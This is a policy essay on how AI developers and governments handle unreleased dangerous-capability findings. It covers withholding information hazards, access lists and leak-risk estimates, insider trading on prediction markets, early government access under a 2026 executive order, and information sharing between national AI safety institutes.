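The sorting test supports announcing publicly that the weaknesses exist and sharing the methods with only a few named recipients. The names of the affected algorithms are harder to sort, because they would show an attacker where to look and a hospital what to replace first.

The agencies kept the names secret, but outsiders started guessing at once. The NSA had published technical guidance with its notice, and on the same day *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) set out what it seemed to imply. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used library of cryptographic software, noticed that the NSA told operators to look for most kinds of elliptic curve except two of the larger ones, and did not tell them to look for RSA, the other main older method. He concluded that the common 256-bit curves, which protect much of the web, were probably broken or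 much weaker than people had thought. Since the discovery came from AI companies and the NSA mentioned no advance in quantum computing, the attack probably ran on ordinary computers. The phrase "immediate and widespread" could mean that it was still expensive to run. Another clue was that the NSA now accepted a combination of old and new methods it had previously opposed, apparently because this was the quickest upgrade available.

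None of this is confirmed, and the main clue is weaker than it looks, because the guidance told operators to look for methods missing from the NSA's approved lists, which were older than the warning. But other hints soon followed. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that one of the 256-bit curves was broken. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) recounts that Prince told people to assume both RSA and elliptic curves were affected, then backed off and advised them to follow the NSA's guidelines.

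By December 4, a foreign intelligence service with good mathematicians had a plausible target, an estimate of the resources the attack required and a British official's word that the attack was real. Without these, it would have had to decide whether to spend months on a search that might find nothing. It still lacked the method, which is probably the hardest part to reproduce, so keeping that secret had some value. The case for withholding the names is weaker, because specialists could infer a likely answer from the guidance while a hospital's IT department had to choose between competing rumours.

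The US government also handled this trade-off in two ways. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian cryptography standards, advised organisations to replace all "quantum-vulnerable" methods faster. That revealed almost nothing about the discovery, but it did not help anyone decide which methods to replace first. The NSA's guidance was more useful to defenders but also told attackers more. Once the NSA had published it, NIST's caution protected very little. Practical advice can reveal details left out of an announcement, so agencies that share a secret need to agree on that advice before any of them publishes.

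### The case against broad hazard claims

A developer that withholds something as an information hazard asks outsiders to trust its judgement about material they cannot see. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes what happened when governments and companies asked for this trust that December. Academic cryptographers were mostly silent. As Soghoian understood it, those who knew the details had promised secrecy and risked losing access if they spoke. People panicked, and Soghoian feared they would rush into an upgrade that needed years of planning and testing. A hurried replacement costs more and can take important systems offline.

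Secrecy also left experts without evidence to debate. On December 3, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Whitehouse called the discovery valid the same day. Both statements were reasonable, since Whitehouse had seen or heard something that the experts had not.

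Outsiders have neither code nor proof for the December findings, but they could check findings published that July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. A cryptography blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains how people can verify such work. The HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code could see whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was a subtler speed-up, and experts had to check that even a computer-verified proof proved the right claim.

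A developer could also label results hazardous when they are merely embarrassing, such as its rate of successful jailbreaks or the fact that it noticed a dangerous ability months late. Anthropic and OpenAI had a motive to do this in 2026, when both were preparing to sell shares to the public and, as Axios put it, had to convince Wall Street while reassuring governments. Governments have motives too. Soghoian argues that the US process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws leans towards secrecy and probably does not cover flaws in mathematics. There is no public evidence that the NSA had known of these weaknesses for years and used them, but if it had, it would have good reason to discourage questions about when anyone found them.

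Some hazards are real, and the December methods are a strong example. Anthropic openly described the July attacks, which affected no system in use, but withheld the December methods, which concern weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet now. Embarrassment is a poor explanation for the difference, because breaking important cryptography makes an AI company look capable. The British confirmation is also some evidence of a real hazard, though Whitehouse got the information from the Americans and did not explain how his agency had checked it.

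So criticism is better aimed at overly broad claims that information must be withheld. Whatever redactions the law allows, a developer can state, for each withheld part, what kind of information it contains, what harm disclosure could do, who outside the company has seen it in full, and when the company will reconsider. A developer could rarely justify withholding a jailbreak rate this way, because the rate does not tell anyone how to perform the jailbreak.

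Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping "exact discovery timelines" secret along with their methods. The timelines probably wouldn't help an attacker much, though they might reveal a little about how long the search took. They would also show outsiders how long banks and hospitals had gone without a warning, and how long insiders had been in a position to sell Bitcoin. The companies could have given the month of each discovery without describing the search.

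## Limiting who knows a finding before release

Once a developer has decided which parts of a finding to publish, those parts have to stay secret until release. Six controls can help: a named access list, separated tasks, late calculation of the headline result, logged access, trading bans, and contracts with outside evaluators. A leak from Australia's statistics agency shows how easily a trusted employee can get around most of them.

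### The Australian statistics leak

Christopher Hill worked at the Australian Bureau of Statistics in Canberra, where he could see economic figures before publication. Lukas Kamay, a friend from university, worked at National Australia Bank in Melbourne. According to The New Daily's *NAB worker jailed for insider trading* (2015), Kamay first suggested the scheme at a birthday party in May 2013. As Hill understood it, they would trade for a year, sometimes lose money on purpose to make the pattern look normal, and make A$50,000 each after tax.

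Hill copied unreleased figures by hand and passed them to Kamay by mobile phone, Taipei Times (2015) reported from the sentencing. The figures included data on the labour force, retail trade, building approvals and private spending, according to the national prosecutor's account, CDPP's *Insider traders KAMAY and HILL*. Kamay used the figures to predict which way the Australian dollar would move, then bet on his predictions with foreign-exchange derivatives. He made more than 45 trades and about A$7 million, and hid most of the money in accounts that Hill did not know about. Hill got A$13,000 and later another A$6,500, less than 0.3% of the profit in total.

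The investigation into Kamay and Hill began after somebody identified suspicious trading in derivatives, according to *Two men sentenced in Australia's largest insider trading case*, a release from ASIC, Australia's markets regulator. Police arrested both men in May 2014, and both pleaded guilty. In March 2015 a judge sentenced Kamay to seven years and three months in prison and Hill to three years and three months. Kamay appealed against his sentence and lost.

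The bureau's controls had raised no alert in about nine months. Staff signed declarations acknowledging that they could be jailed for leaking, only some of them could open sensitive figures, and the bureau reviewed the access logs. But because Hill was allowed to see the figures, nothing in the logs looked wrong. SBS's *ABS controls fail to trigger insider alert* reports this from Senate testimony by the bureau's acting head, Jonathan Palmer. Someone in Hill's position only has to pass on one total, or hint that it will surprise the market, and can do so without carrying papers out of the building, as Edwin Holmes did with his window blind.

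The bureau hired Belinda Gibson, a former deputy chair of the markets regulator, to review its controls. According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Independent review will help ABS maintain a strong information security culture* (2014), she found no systemic problem but recommended improvements in access controls, training, financial disclosures and computer monitoring. The bureau's *Annual Report, 2014-15* (2015) says that the bureau had by then carried out all but three of the recommendations. Gibson also found the controls broadly in line with those of similar agencies, which the bureau took as reassurance, though it could equally mean that those agencies would have missed Hill too.

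### Lists, separated tasks and logs

An access list names each person who may see the finding and records which part they may see, why they need it and when their access begins. It has to include the people who administer the shared folders and dashboards where results appear, since they can read the scores as easily as the testers can. Google did not restrict access to some of its 2025 search rankings in this way. When prosecutors charged one of its engineers with betting on them, the company said the engineer had used "a tool available to all employees", according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026).

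Separating tasks means few people on the list see the whole finding. The team testing a model on biology does not need the hacking scores, and whoever drafts the announcement needs the headline result but not the transcripts. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, recommend separated duties and "least privilege", which gives evaluators only what their role requires. But they also argue that outside evaluators do better work if they can see the developer's internal results, because they can spot what the developer missed. A developer can meet both aims fairly well by showing each evaluator only the internal results in its own field.

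Calculating the headline result late protects the national corn figure, but it helps less with dangerous-capability findings. Software can score the automated tests and keep the scores encrypted until a final meeting. However, somebody has to watch a hacking test while it runs, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, and that person sees what the model can do.

Access logs record who opened which file and when. Hill's case shows that they are poor at catching a leaker who has a legitimate reason to open the file. They are better at catching people who have no such reason, and after a leak they shorten the list of suspects. If all employees can open the file, the log may contain hundreds of names and be of little use for either purpose.

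### Counting person-days

A developer can compare arrangements by counting person-days of exposure, the number of people who know a finding multiplied by the days for which they hold it before release. Suppose that each person has the same small chance, h, of leaking on any given day, and that nobody's behaviour affects anyone else's. The chance that no leak happens on one person-day is 1 − h. Over N person-days it is (1 − h) multiplied by itself N times, which for a small h is very close to exp(−h × N). So:

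chance of a leak = 1 − exp(−h × person-days of exposure)

The table uses an h of 1 in 50,000. That value is an assumption chosen for illustration.

| Who knows, and for how long | Person-days | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 12 people for one day | 12 | 0.02% |
| 12 people for 30 days | 360 | 0.7% |
| 12 people for 30 days, and 300 more for one day | 660 | 1.3% |
| 300 people for 30 days | 9,000 | 16% |

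Most of the risk in the last row comes from telling 300 people a month early. A developer that wants its whole technical staff to read a finding before the public does can wait until the day before release, which keeps the risk near 1% at this h. But employees told that late have little time to object if the company has softened the finding.

Nobody knows the value of h. Australia's bureau called the Hill case unprecedented in more than 100 years, but its record, like the crop forecasters', includes only detected leaks. The value must also depend on the stakes. A result that could earn a trader millions gives outsiders a reason to seek out someone on the list, as Kamay did. An estimate based on a statistics office may therefore be of little use to an AI developer.

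Leaks are not independent either. Hill leaked repeatedly because his first leak worked. One stolen password can expose everything a team has stored, and a workplace where people gossip about results makes everyone in it more likely to talk. Suppose that nine workplaces in ten never leak, and that h is 1 in 5,000 in the tenth. The average h is still 1 in 50,000, but the risk from 9,000 person-days is now zero in nine of the workplaces and 83% in the tenth. The average risk across all ten is about 8%, half of what the formula gives. A developer cannot easily tell which kind of workplace it runs.

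The formula is therefore much better for comparing two plans within one organisation than for estimating the chance of a leak. If h is roughly the same under both plans and the risks are small, a plan with half the person-days has about half the risk, even if h is unknown.

### Why the crop lockup does not fit

The crop forecasters produce the national figure in one night, but an AI evaluation takes days or weeks, and the testers see the results as they arrive. Charnock and colleagues describe outside evaluations lasting from less than a week to more than 20 working days. A single run can last longer than a lockup, as Astra's 29-hour browser attack did.

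At the Senate hearing, Senator Mark Bishop asked whether Australia's statistics bureau could lock up its staff from the time they finished a report until it was published, as the government does with journalists for six hours before the budget. Palmer replied that this was impractical because staff sometimes finished reports days in advance. It would be even less practical for an AI developer, which would have to confine its testers for weeks.

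Shortening the tests instead would do more harm than good. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with more time can design tests for the particular model, fix faulty ones and run them again, which makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability. Ten outside evaluators add 50 person-days of exposure in five days and 280 in four weeks. At the assumed h, the longer evaluation raises the chance of a leak from 0.1% to about 0.6%. The developer would reduce exposure far more by cutting the number of its own employees who hear the result early.

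The other obstacle is that anyone with access to an unreleased model can run a public hacking benchmark on it and get roughly the developer's score, without opening any restricted files. With better supporting software, they may get a higher score. By contrast, a trader who wants the corn figure early cannot survey the country's farms overnight. A list of who has access to an AI finding is therefore incomplete unless it includes everyone who can use the model.

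Limiting access to the model matters most for versions without safeguards, which a developer can restrict to the testers who need them. The developer can also log the questions people put to the model as well as the files they open. Even so, many employees may be using an unreleased model for ordinary work, and some will notice that it has become very good at finding software flaws. They could then make a good guess at the official judgement without being told it. Once early customers have the model, secrecy about its general abilities protects very little, so the developer should publish the headline result no later than the day it gives them access.

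### Trading bans and prediction markets

Because so many people can work out a finding for themselves, a developer also needs to stop them from profiting from it. A trading ban forbids staff to bet on anything the finding could affect, or to help someone else do so. The ban has to start before the tests begin and apply whatever the results are. If the developer imposed it only after a worrying result, staff could infer the result from the ban.

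The ban has to cover prediction markets, including bets on release dates. In early 2026, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo told staff that the company had fired an employee who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the message from a report by Wired. OpenAI said its policies prohibit such bets but did not describe the trades, so they may have been unrelated to a test result.

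In a similar case in May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google security engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. According to the complaint, Spagnuolo looked up Google's unpublished list of the most-searched people of 2025 and bet on the prediction market Polymarket that the singer D4vd would top it, when the market's odds of that were close to zero. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* puts the gain from such bets at more than $1.2 million. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, sued Spagnuolo the same day. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions* describes Spagnuolo as based in Switzerland, so living abroad did not prevent either case.

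Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) describes the case against Spagnuolo as the first prediction-market insider trading charge against an employee of a public company. It advises companies to check whether their trading and confidentiality policies cover prediction markets. The charges remain allegations, and Spagnuolo asked the court to dismiss them in September. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) summarises his defence in its headline.

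Government testers need the same ban. Earlier that spring, prosecutors had charged a US soldier with using knowledge of the raid that removed Venezuela's president to bet on Polymarket. The soldier, who had helped plan the raid, pleaded not guilty. Akin Gump's *DOJ and CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases in Prediction Markets* (2026) concludes from the two cases that misusing corporate or government information on these markets can lead to fraud charges. An employee of a safety institute who bet on a model's release date would risk similar charges.

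According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, Polymarket and Kalshi have courted insiders on the grounds that their bets add a "signal" to the noise. Informed bets do make a price more accurate, but if the bets concerned an unreleased finding, attackers and rivals could infer from the price what the insider knew. The developer would have no say in when they learned it.

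A ban on staff trading would not have stopped Kamay, who did not work for the bureau. Hill did not need a trading account of his own, and the payments were small enough to escape notice. Bans mostly restrain people who would not look for an accomplice. They also give an employer clear grounds to dismiss someone, which is useful when a prosecution is slow or uncertain.

### When a finding is inside information

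US securities law forbids people to trade on material nonpublic information in breach of a duty of trust or confidence. Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. It stops being nonpublic once it has reached investors generally and they have had time to absorb it. When an event is uncertain, courts consider both its probability and the size of its effect, so a provisional finding can be material. OpenAI's first conclusion about Astra in August might have been material if the company's shares had been publicly traded, because it made a delay to an important product more likely.

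Whether a finding is material also depends on which company's shares are being traded. A small change in a model's refusal rate would rarely matter to any company's investors, but a serious flaw in a widely used database could matter a great deal to investors in the company that sells it, even if the developer whose model found the flaw is privately held. An employee of that developer who bet against the database company's shares would be misusing the employer's information. Lawyers call this misappropriation, and it can also apply to an outside evaluator who trades on a finding after promising to keep it confidential.

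Bets on release dates and sales of Bitcoin fall mainly under commodities law. The law firm Gesmer says that the CFTC modelled Rule 180.1, its rule for commodities, on the main securities fraud rule, and that the case against Spagnuolo closely follows the misappropriation theory. The rule applies whether or not the employer is a listed company, so any insider who sold Bitcoin ahead of the December cryptography warning could have faced a similar case.

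Trading on unreleased findings becomes a bigger problem once an AI developer lists its shares on a stock exchange. Employees and investors already trade shares in private AI companies, and the fraud rules apply to those sales. After a listing, anyone can buy or sell within seconds, so learning a day early whether a model has been judged to cross a capability threshold is worth far more. Listed companies usually bar insiders from trading in the weeks before they report earnings. An AI developer would need to do the same during major evaluations, which don't follow a regular schedule.

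Listing also restricts whom the company may tell. Under Regulation FD, a US rule on fair disclosure, a listed company that gives material information to analysts, fund managers or shareholders likely to trade on it must also publish that information, at the same time if the disclosure was deliberate and promptly if it was accidental. The rule exempts disclosures to people who have agreed to keep the information confidential, so the company can still brief its evaluators. A casual hint is riskier. If OpenAI had been listed in August 2026 and investors had been in the room, its staff's remark to a security conference about slower testing might have forced it to issue a public statement that day.

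US law does not generally require a listed company to publish every material fact as soon as it learns it. The company may withhold a bad evaluation result for a time, provided that it does not mislead investors or sell them shares while hiding it. At Anthropic and OpenAI, which were both preparing to list in 2026, lawyers will ask about evaluation results before every sale of shares. More people will therefore know about a finding, but a bad one will also be harder to hide.

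### Contracts with outside evaluators

Outside evaluators are on the access list but are not employees, so a developer has to control them by contract. These contracts are mostly private. Charnock and colleagues say the usual documents are a non-disclosure agreement, an engagement letter, and agreed rules for how the evaluator will work. They also recommend several controls that other industries use, including temporary accounts that expire automatically, rooms where visitors read documents on site, and a ban on connecting outside devices to wireless networks. They consider a leak by an evaluator possible but unlikely. They also worry that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry what they learn from one to another.

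Financial auditors have worked under strict confidentiality for much longer than AI evaluators, but an employee of KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, reportedly faces charges over bets on audit clients on Polymarket, a prediction market (Tupikova, 2026). An evaluator's contract should therefore contain its own trading ban that names prediction markets and covers all staff who can see the results.

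The confidentiality clause needs an end date for each part of the finding. The evaluator could discuss the headline result from the time of release, and a software flaw once the software's maker has fixed it. Without an end date, the evaluator would have to stay silent even if the developer later described the results misleadingly.

Developers will also want to review an evaluator's draft, which is reasonable because it may contain a working attack or a factual mistake. The contract can give the developer a fixed number of days to request corrections and the removal of information hazards, but no power over the evaluator's conclusions. If the two sides disagree about whether a passage is hazardous, someone with no stake in the launch should decide.

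The evaluator's right to publish matters most. Irregular published its own breakdown of Astra's hacking results, so OpenAI at least sometimes lets evaluators publish. Whether OpenAI could have stopped Irregular depends on their contract. If a developer can refuse permission, or can hold back publication indefinitely by not launching the model, hiring an outside evaluator means more people know the finding but doesn't ensure that the public ever learns it. A contract can prevent this by setting a date after which the evaluator may publish its headline result, whether or not the model has launched.

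## Giving governments early access

A developer may need to tell a government about a finding early, but it has little recourse if the government leaks it. It can dismiss an employee or sue an evaluator who does the same. Statistical agencies have shown unreleased figures to presidents and ministers for decades, and this has worked badly enough that Britain's national statistics office has almost entirely stopped doing it.

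### The US rule on economic figures

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for releasing the US government's principal economic indicators, which include the monthly jobs report. The basic rules are in OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation of Principal Federal Economic Indicators* (1985), which officials call Directive No. 3. Under the directive, an agency sends its figures to the president through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers as soon as they are available. The agency may show them to other people only if its head has set security conditions and those people have agreed to them. It can give out figures under embargo no more than 30 minutes before the release time.

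The 30-minute limit does not apply to the president. White House economic officials receive the jobs report on Thursday afternoon, before its release at 8:30 on Friday morning, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026). The Department of Agriculture, however, makes the president's economists read the crop reports inside its lockup.

After the release, officials outside the agency must wait to comment, so that the public can see the figures before politicians interpret them. The wait was one hour in 1985. OMB's *Update of Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (2024) cut it to 30 minutes, and *Laws, Policies, and Guidance Relevant to the U.S. Federal Statistical System*, the government's own list, gives that version as current. Agency staff whose job is to explain the data can speak at once.

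None of the 12 people and organisations that commented on the change supported it. Several, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the jobs report, feared that the public would suspect political interference if officials began commenting sooner. Some added that people who distrusted the figures might stop answering surveys. OMB replied that markets absorb at least part of the news within seconds, that most press stories appear well before half an hour has passed, and that governors and members of Congress start commenting within minutes. It admitted that it could not directly measure whether the public confuses the figures with the commentary. Its evidence also concerns reports that people can read quickly. A system card takes far longer, so half an hour would be too short for an AI finding.

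The period of silence is counted from the actual release, even if that is late. Of more than 3,700 releases in ten years, OMB knew of five that unexpectedly came out at least 30 minutes late, the longest by two hours. In those cases, an official who went by the scheduled time could have commented on figures that nobody outside government had seen.

### Two disclosures by a president

At 7:21 a.m. on June 1, 2018, President Donald Trump wrote on Twitter, "Looking forward to seeing the employment numbers at 8:30 this morning." Treasury yields jumped and the dollar rose within seconds, according to AP's *Trump’s teasing jobs report tweet raises questions* (2018). Larry Kudlow, director of the National Economic Council, said he had already briefed Trump on the numbers. The briefing took place the night before, according to Bloomberg News' *Trump roils jobs day with thumbs-up tweet before data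 released* (2018). At 8:30 the Labor Department reported 223,000 new jobs, more than forecasters had expected, and the lowest unemployment rate since 1969.

Trump's message contained no figure, but traders guessed that he had seen the report and would not have drawn attention to a bad one. If a president regularly drew attention to good reports before their release, traders would take silence as bad news. An AI finding could leak in the same way if a minister who had seen it abruptly cancelled an appearance with the developer's chief executive.

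The second disclosure did include figures. At 8:20 p.m. on Thursday, January 8, 2026, Trump posted a chart of changes in employment since the previous January. It showed that businesses had added 654,000 jobs and government at all levels had cut 181,000. The totals matched the report the Labor Department published the next morning, according to CBS News' *Trump posted some U.S. jobs data*. Trump told reporters, "When people give me things, I post them." A White House official called the post an "inadvertent public disclosure of aggregate data" and said the White House was reviewing its procedures.

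The officials who receive the report sign confidentiality agreements, but they also write a summary for the president, who is not covered by those agreements. Newsday traced the chart the president published to that summary.

This time the markets barely moved. The chart had no unemployment rate, and its running totals combined December's hiring with corrections to earlier months, so traders could not work out the main figure from it. Bloomberg's *Trump Posted Unpublished Jobs Data Early on Social Media* (2026) says the jobs report can move markets by trillions of dollars, which suggests how much the gaps in the chart mattered. Erica Groshen, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, said that early disclosure can lead to fines and even jail, but that earlier breaches had usually brought only light punishment.

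OMB is part of the president's executive office, so it is badly placed to discipline a president who breaks its directive. An agency can realistically control only what it hands over and when. A developer that writes a summary for a head of government should assume that people who have signed no confidentiality agreement will read it, and should leave out anything it could not accept being made public that evening.

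### Why Britain stopped

Until 2017, British ministers and officials routinely saw figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) before publication. John Pullinger, then the National Statistician, warned the board of the UK Statistics Authority in December 2016 that early access was growing and was damaging trust in the figures. From March 1, 2017, he cut the number of people with early access and how long they had the data before publication. By June he concluded that the cuts were not working. He wrote in *Letter from John Pullinger to Sir David Norgrove 15 June 2017* (2017) that the likely harm to public trust outweighed any public benefit from early access, and he ended it from July 1.

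Pullinger cited a letter to *The Times* from 114 academics and other experts. The executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, which had campaigned against early access, pointed out in The Conversation that the number of signatories matched the "absurdly high number" of people with early access to that day's labour market figures. Research Professional News (2017) adds that the decision followed reports of suspicious market movements before releases. Pullinger's letter does not mention those movements, and they do not prove that anyone with early access leaked the figures.

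If 114 people each held a monthly figure for one day, they would accumulate 1,368 person-days of exposure in a year. At the made-up leak rate used earlier, 1 in 50,000 per person-day, that implies a 2.7% chance of at least one leak a year. An agency might accept that risk, but the objection about trust applies even if nobody leaks, because ministers can prepare their account of a bad figure while the opposition and the press know nothing. In *Letter from Sir David Norgrove to John Pullinger 15 June 2017* (2017), the authority's chair welcomed the decision because the authority did not believe that ministers should see statistics before Parliament and the public did.

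The change covered only the statistics that the ONS produces. Government departments publish many others, and The Conversation reported in 2017 that they still gave ministers early access. The ONS can make exceptions, but its policy is to publish the details of each one. The Bank of England has obtained an exception for labour market figures. Unlike most ministers, the Bank may have to make a decision that depends on the figures, because it sets interest rates.

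### Who needs to act before the public knows

Early access to economic statistics mostly helps officials with presentation. A finance minister who hears a jobs figure on Thursday afternoon can prepare an answer for Friday's reporters but cannot change employment by then. Early access to an AI finding can also help officials reduce the danger. If a new model can break into software that hospitals and power companies use, officials who learn this a month early can spend the month patching. Pullinger's comparison of benefit and harm may then favour telling them early.

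Only some officials need early access, and only to some findings. The people who run a government's networks needed early warning of the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026, but a minister's press office did not. No official needs early notice of a poor score on a biology test, because nobody has to act on it before the public hears of it.

Before sharing a finding, a developer can ask an agency what it will do before the release time that it could not do afterwards. An agency that can name the systems it will patch and the team that will patch them has a good case for weeks of notice, while one that only wants to prepare for questions needs an hour or two.

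Governments can also use a dangerous-capability finding against other people, a problem statisticians do not face. The NSA protects sensitive American networks and also spies on foreign ones, so it can benefit from fixing a newly found flaw or from leaving it open. A promise of secrecy would not prevent this use, so the agency would also have to promise not to exploit what it learns.

### Executive Order 14409

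The US government has had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. In May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said the two older agreements had new terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On June 2 Trump signed an executive order that set up a more formal process centred on the NSA. The text is in the Federal Register under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

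The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it next.

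Those 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may itself come long before the public release. If the partners have the model for another month, some officials will have known about its capabilities for two months by the time the public finds out. Government access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order does not specify these requirements, and the government shows the finished framework only to the companies taking part, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.

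The requirements mainly protect the developer's model from careless or dishonest officials. The order covers the officials' findings in much less detail. Officials may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't require them to publish anything. A developer could therefore publish the finding from its own tests, while the government's finding on the same model may be classified. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a law firm's analysis by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, advises developers to consider whether their staff will need security clearances. Without them, the people who wrote the system card might not be allowed to know that the government had reached a different conclusion.

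The classified tests cover only hacking, so a developer that finds its model can help make a biological weapon has to report the finding another way. The order also creates a separate clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to check reported software flaws and coordinate the distribution of patches. It resembles the coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2024, but it handles individual flaws, not the abilities behind them. Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A developer might therefore have to brief two parts of the same government, which would increase the number of people who know about the finding.

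### How voluntary the process is

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The government still had considerable influence over releases that summer. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reported on June 25 that OpenAI was planning a limited rollout of its next model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model". By then, Anthropic had revoked access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a Commerce Department directive. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

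Levi and colleagues note that the order contains no penalty for staying out, but that a developer that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts or to be considered a trusted partner. The same pressure can affect findings as well as models. Suppose an official who has seen an unreleased result asks the developer to postpone it or soften a sentence. A developer that needs the same official's cooperation for its next launch will find it hard to refuse, regardless of the order's terms on licensing.

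### Reports to Brussels and Sacramento

Some governments also require developers by law to share information. The EU AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and it requires the authorities to protect any trade secrets they receive. Developers that signed the accompanying code of practice, published in 2025, also agreed to give the Office a safety report on each such model by the time it goes on the market. The report is useful for supervision, but it may come too late for anyone who has to patch a system before customers get the model.

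California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers models that a company uses internally as well as those it sells. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, which protects sensitive details but also prevents journalists from comparing what a company told the state with what it told customers.

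When a developer sends a summary every quarter, whatever it contains, its arrival doesn't reveal that something has happened. A sudden request to see a minister would reveal this to everyone who hears of the meeting. Urgent findings can't wait for the end of the quarter, so a developer also needs a separate channel for emergencies, ideally one it already uses for routine calls.

### Which government tests first

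Developers voluntarily let the UK AI Security Institute test their models before release. On September 24, 2026, Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and that it had followed this policy with every new frontier model.

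Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute, which tests models for a US ally. Its announcement said the model was "only available to a set of U ..." and that the company was working with the US government to expand access at home and abroad. Politico took this as a sign that Anthropic was complying, although neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would comment.

The security argument for giving the US access first has some merit. If the US needs a month to patch its networks, each foreign tester who learns about the model during that month is one more person who might leak. But the added risk is small compared with the risk from the American partner organisations. At the same made-up leak rate, 20 British testers working for 30 days would add 600 person-days and a 1.2% chance of a leak. If the American partners had 300 users between them, the chance over the same 30 days would be about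 16%. British hospitals and banks also run much of the same software as American ones, so the reason for warning Washington early also applies to London.

Testing in sequence also takes longer. If two governments each need 30 days, the developer has to wait 60 days before release or give the second government less time than it needs. A company with a launch date will be tempted to shorten the second test. If the governments worked in parallel, both could finish within 30 days. A second team with different methods may also find an ability that the first missed. Bloomberg calls the British institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, which is a good reason to include it.

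Despite the request, the institute still tested models that were already on sale, and it published its results on GPT-6 Astra on September 28. By October 11 the Telegraph was reporting that the Trump administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give Britain early access. Reuters reported in the Straits Times article *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) that representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

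The restriction had been public for less than three weeks. It may have affected Mythos 5.1, and no other affected model is known. Still, a request to two companies was enough to threaten the British institute's early access, and another could do the same. A developer could reduce that risk by publicly promising in advance to give both governments access on the same day. A legal order would override the promise, but officials would have to issue that order openly instead of making a private request.

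### What safety institutes should tell each other

Once an AI safety institute (AISI) has tested a model, it has to decide whether to tell its counterparts in other countries. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way to choose what to share within an international network of these institutes, which first met in 2024. An institute would first ask whether sharing a piece of information would build trust, agreement or skill among the members. It would then ask whether the information contains company secrets or could threaten national security, and whether a leak would help someone build more capable AI or misuse AI.

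| Thurnherr's advice | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for evaluations and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Results of pre-release tests once the model is out, results of later tests, detailed test methods, early research, forecasts of risks |
| Do not share with the whole network | Results of pre-release tests before the model is out, access to unreleased models, company secrets, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies |

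The same test result moves from the bottom row to the middle one on the day the developer releases the model. Thurnherr would hold it back until then mainly because institutes depend on companies' cooperation. If British testers passed an unreleased result to a dozen countries and it reached a competitor, developers might stop giving the testers models. Leaked results could also point rivals and attackers towards promising lines of work. Thurnherr allows that some of the most sensitive material might still go to individual trusted allies.

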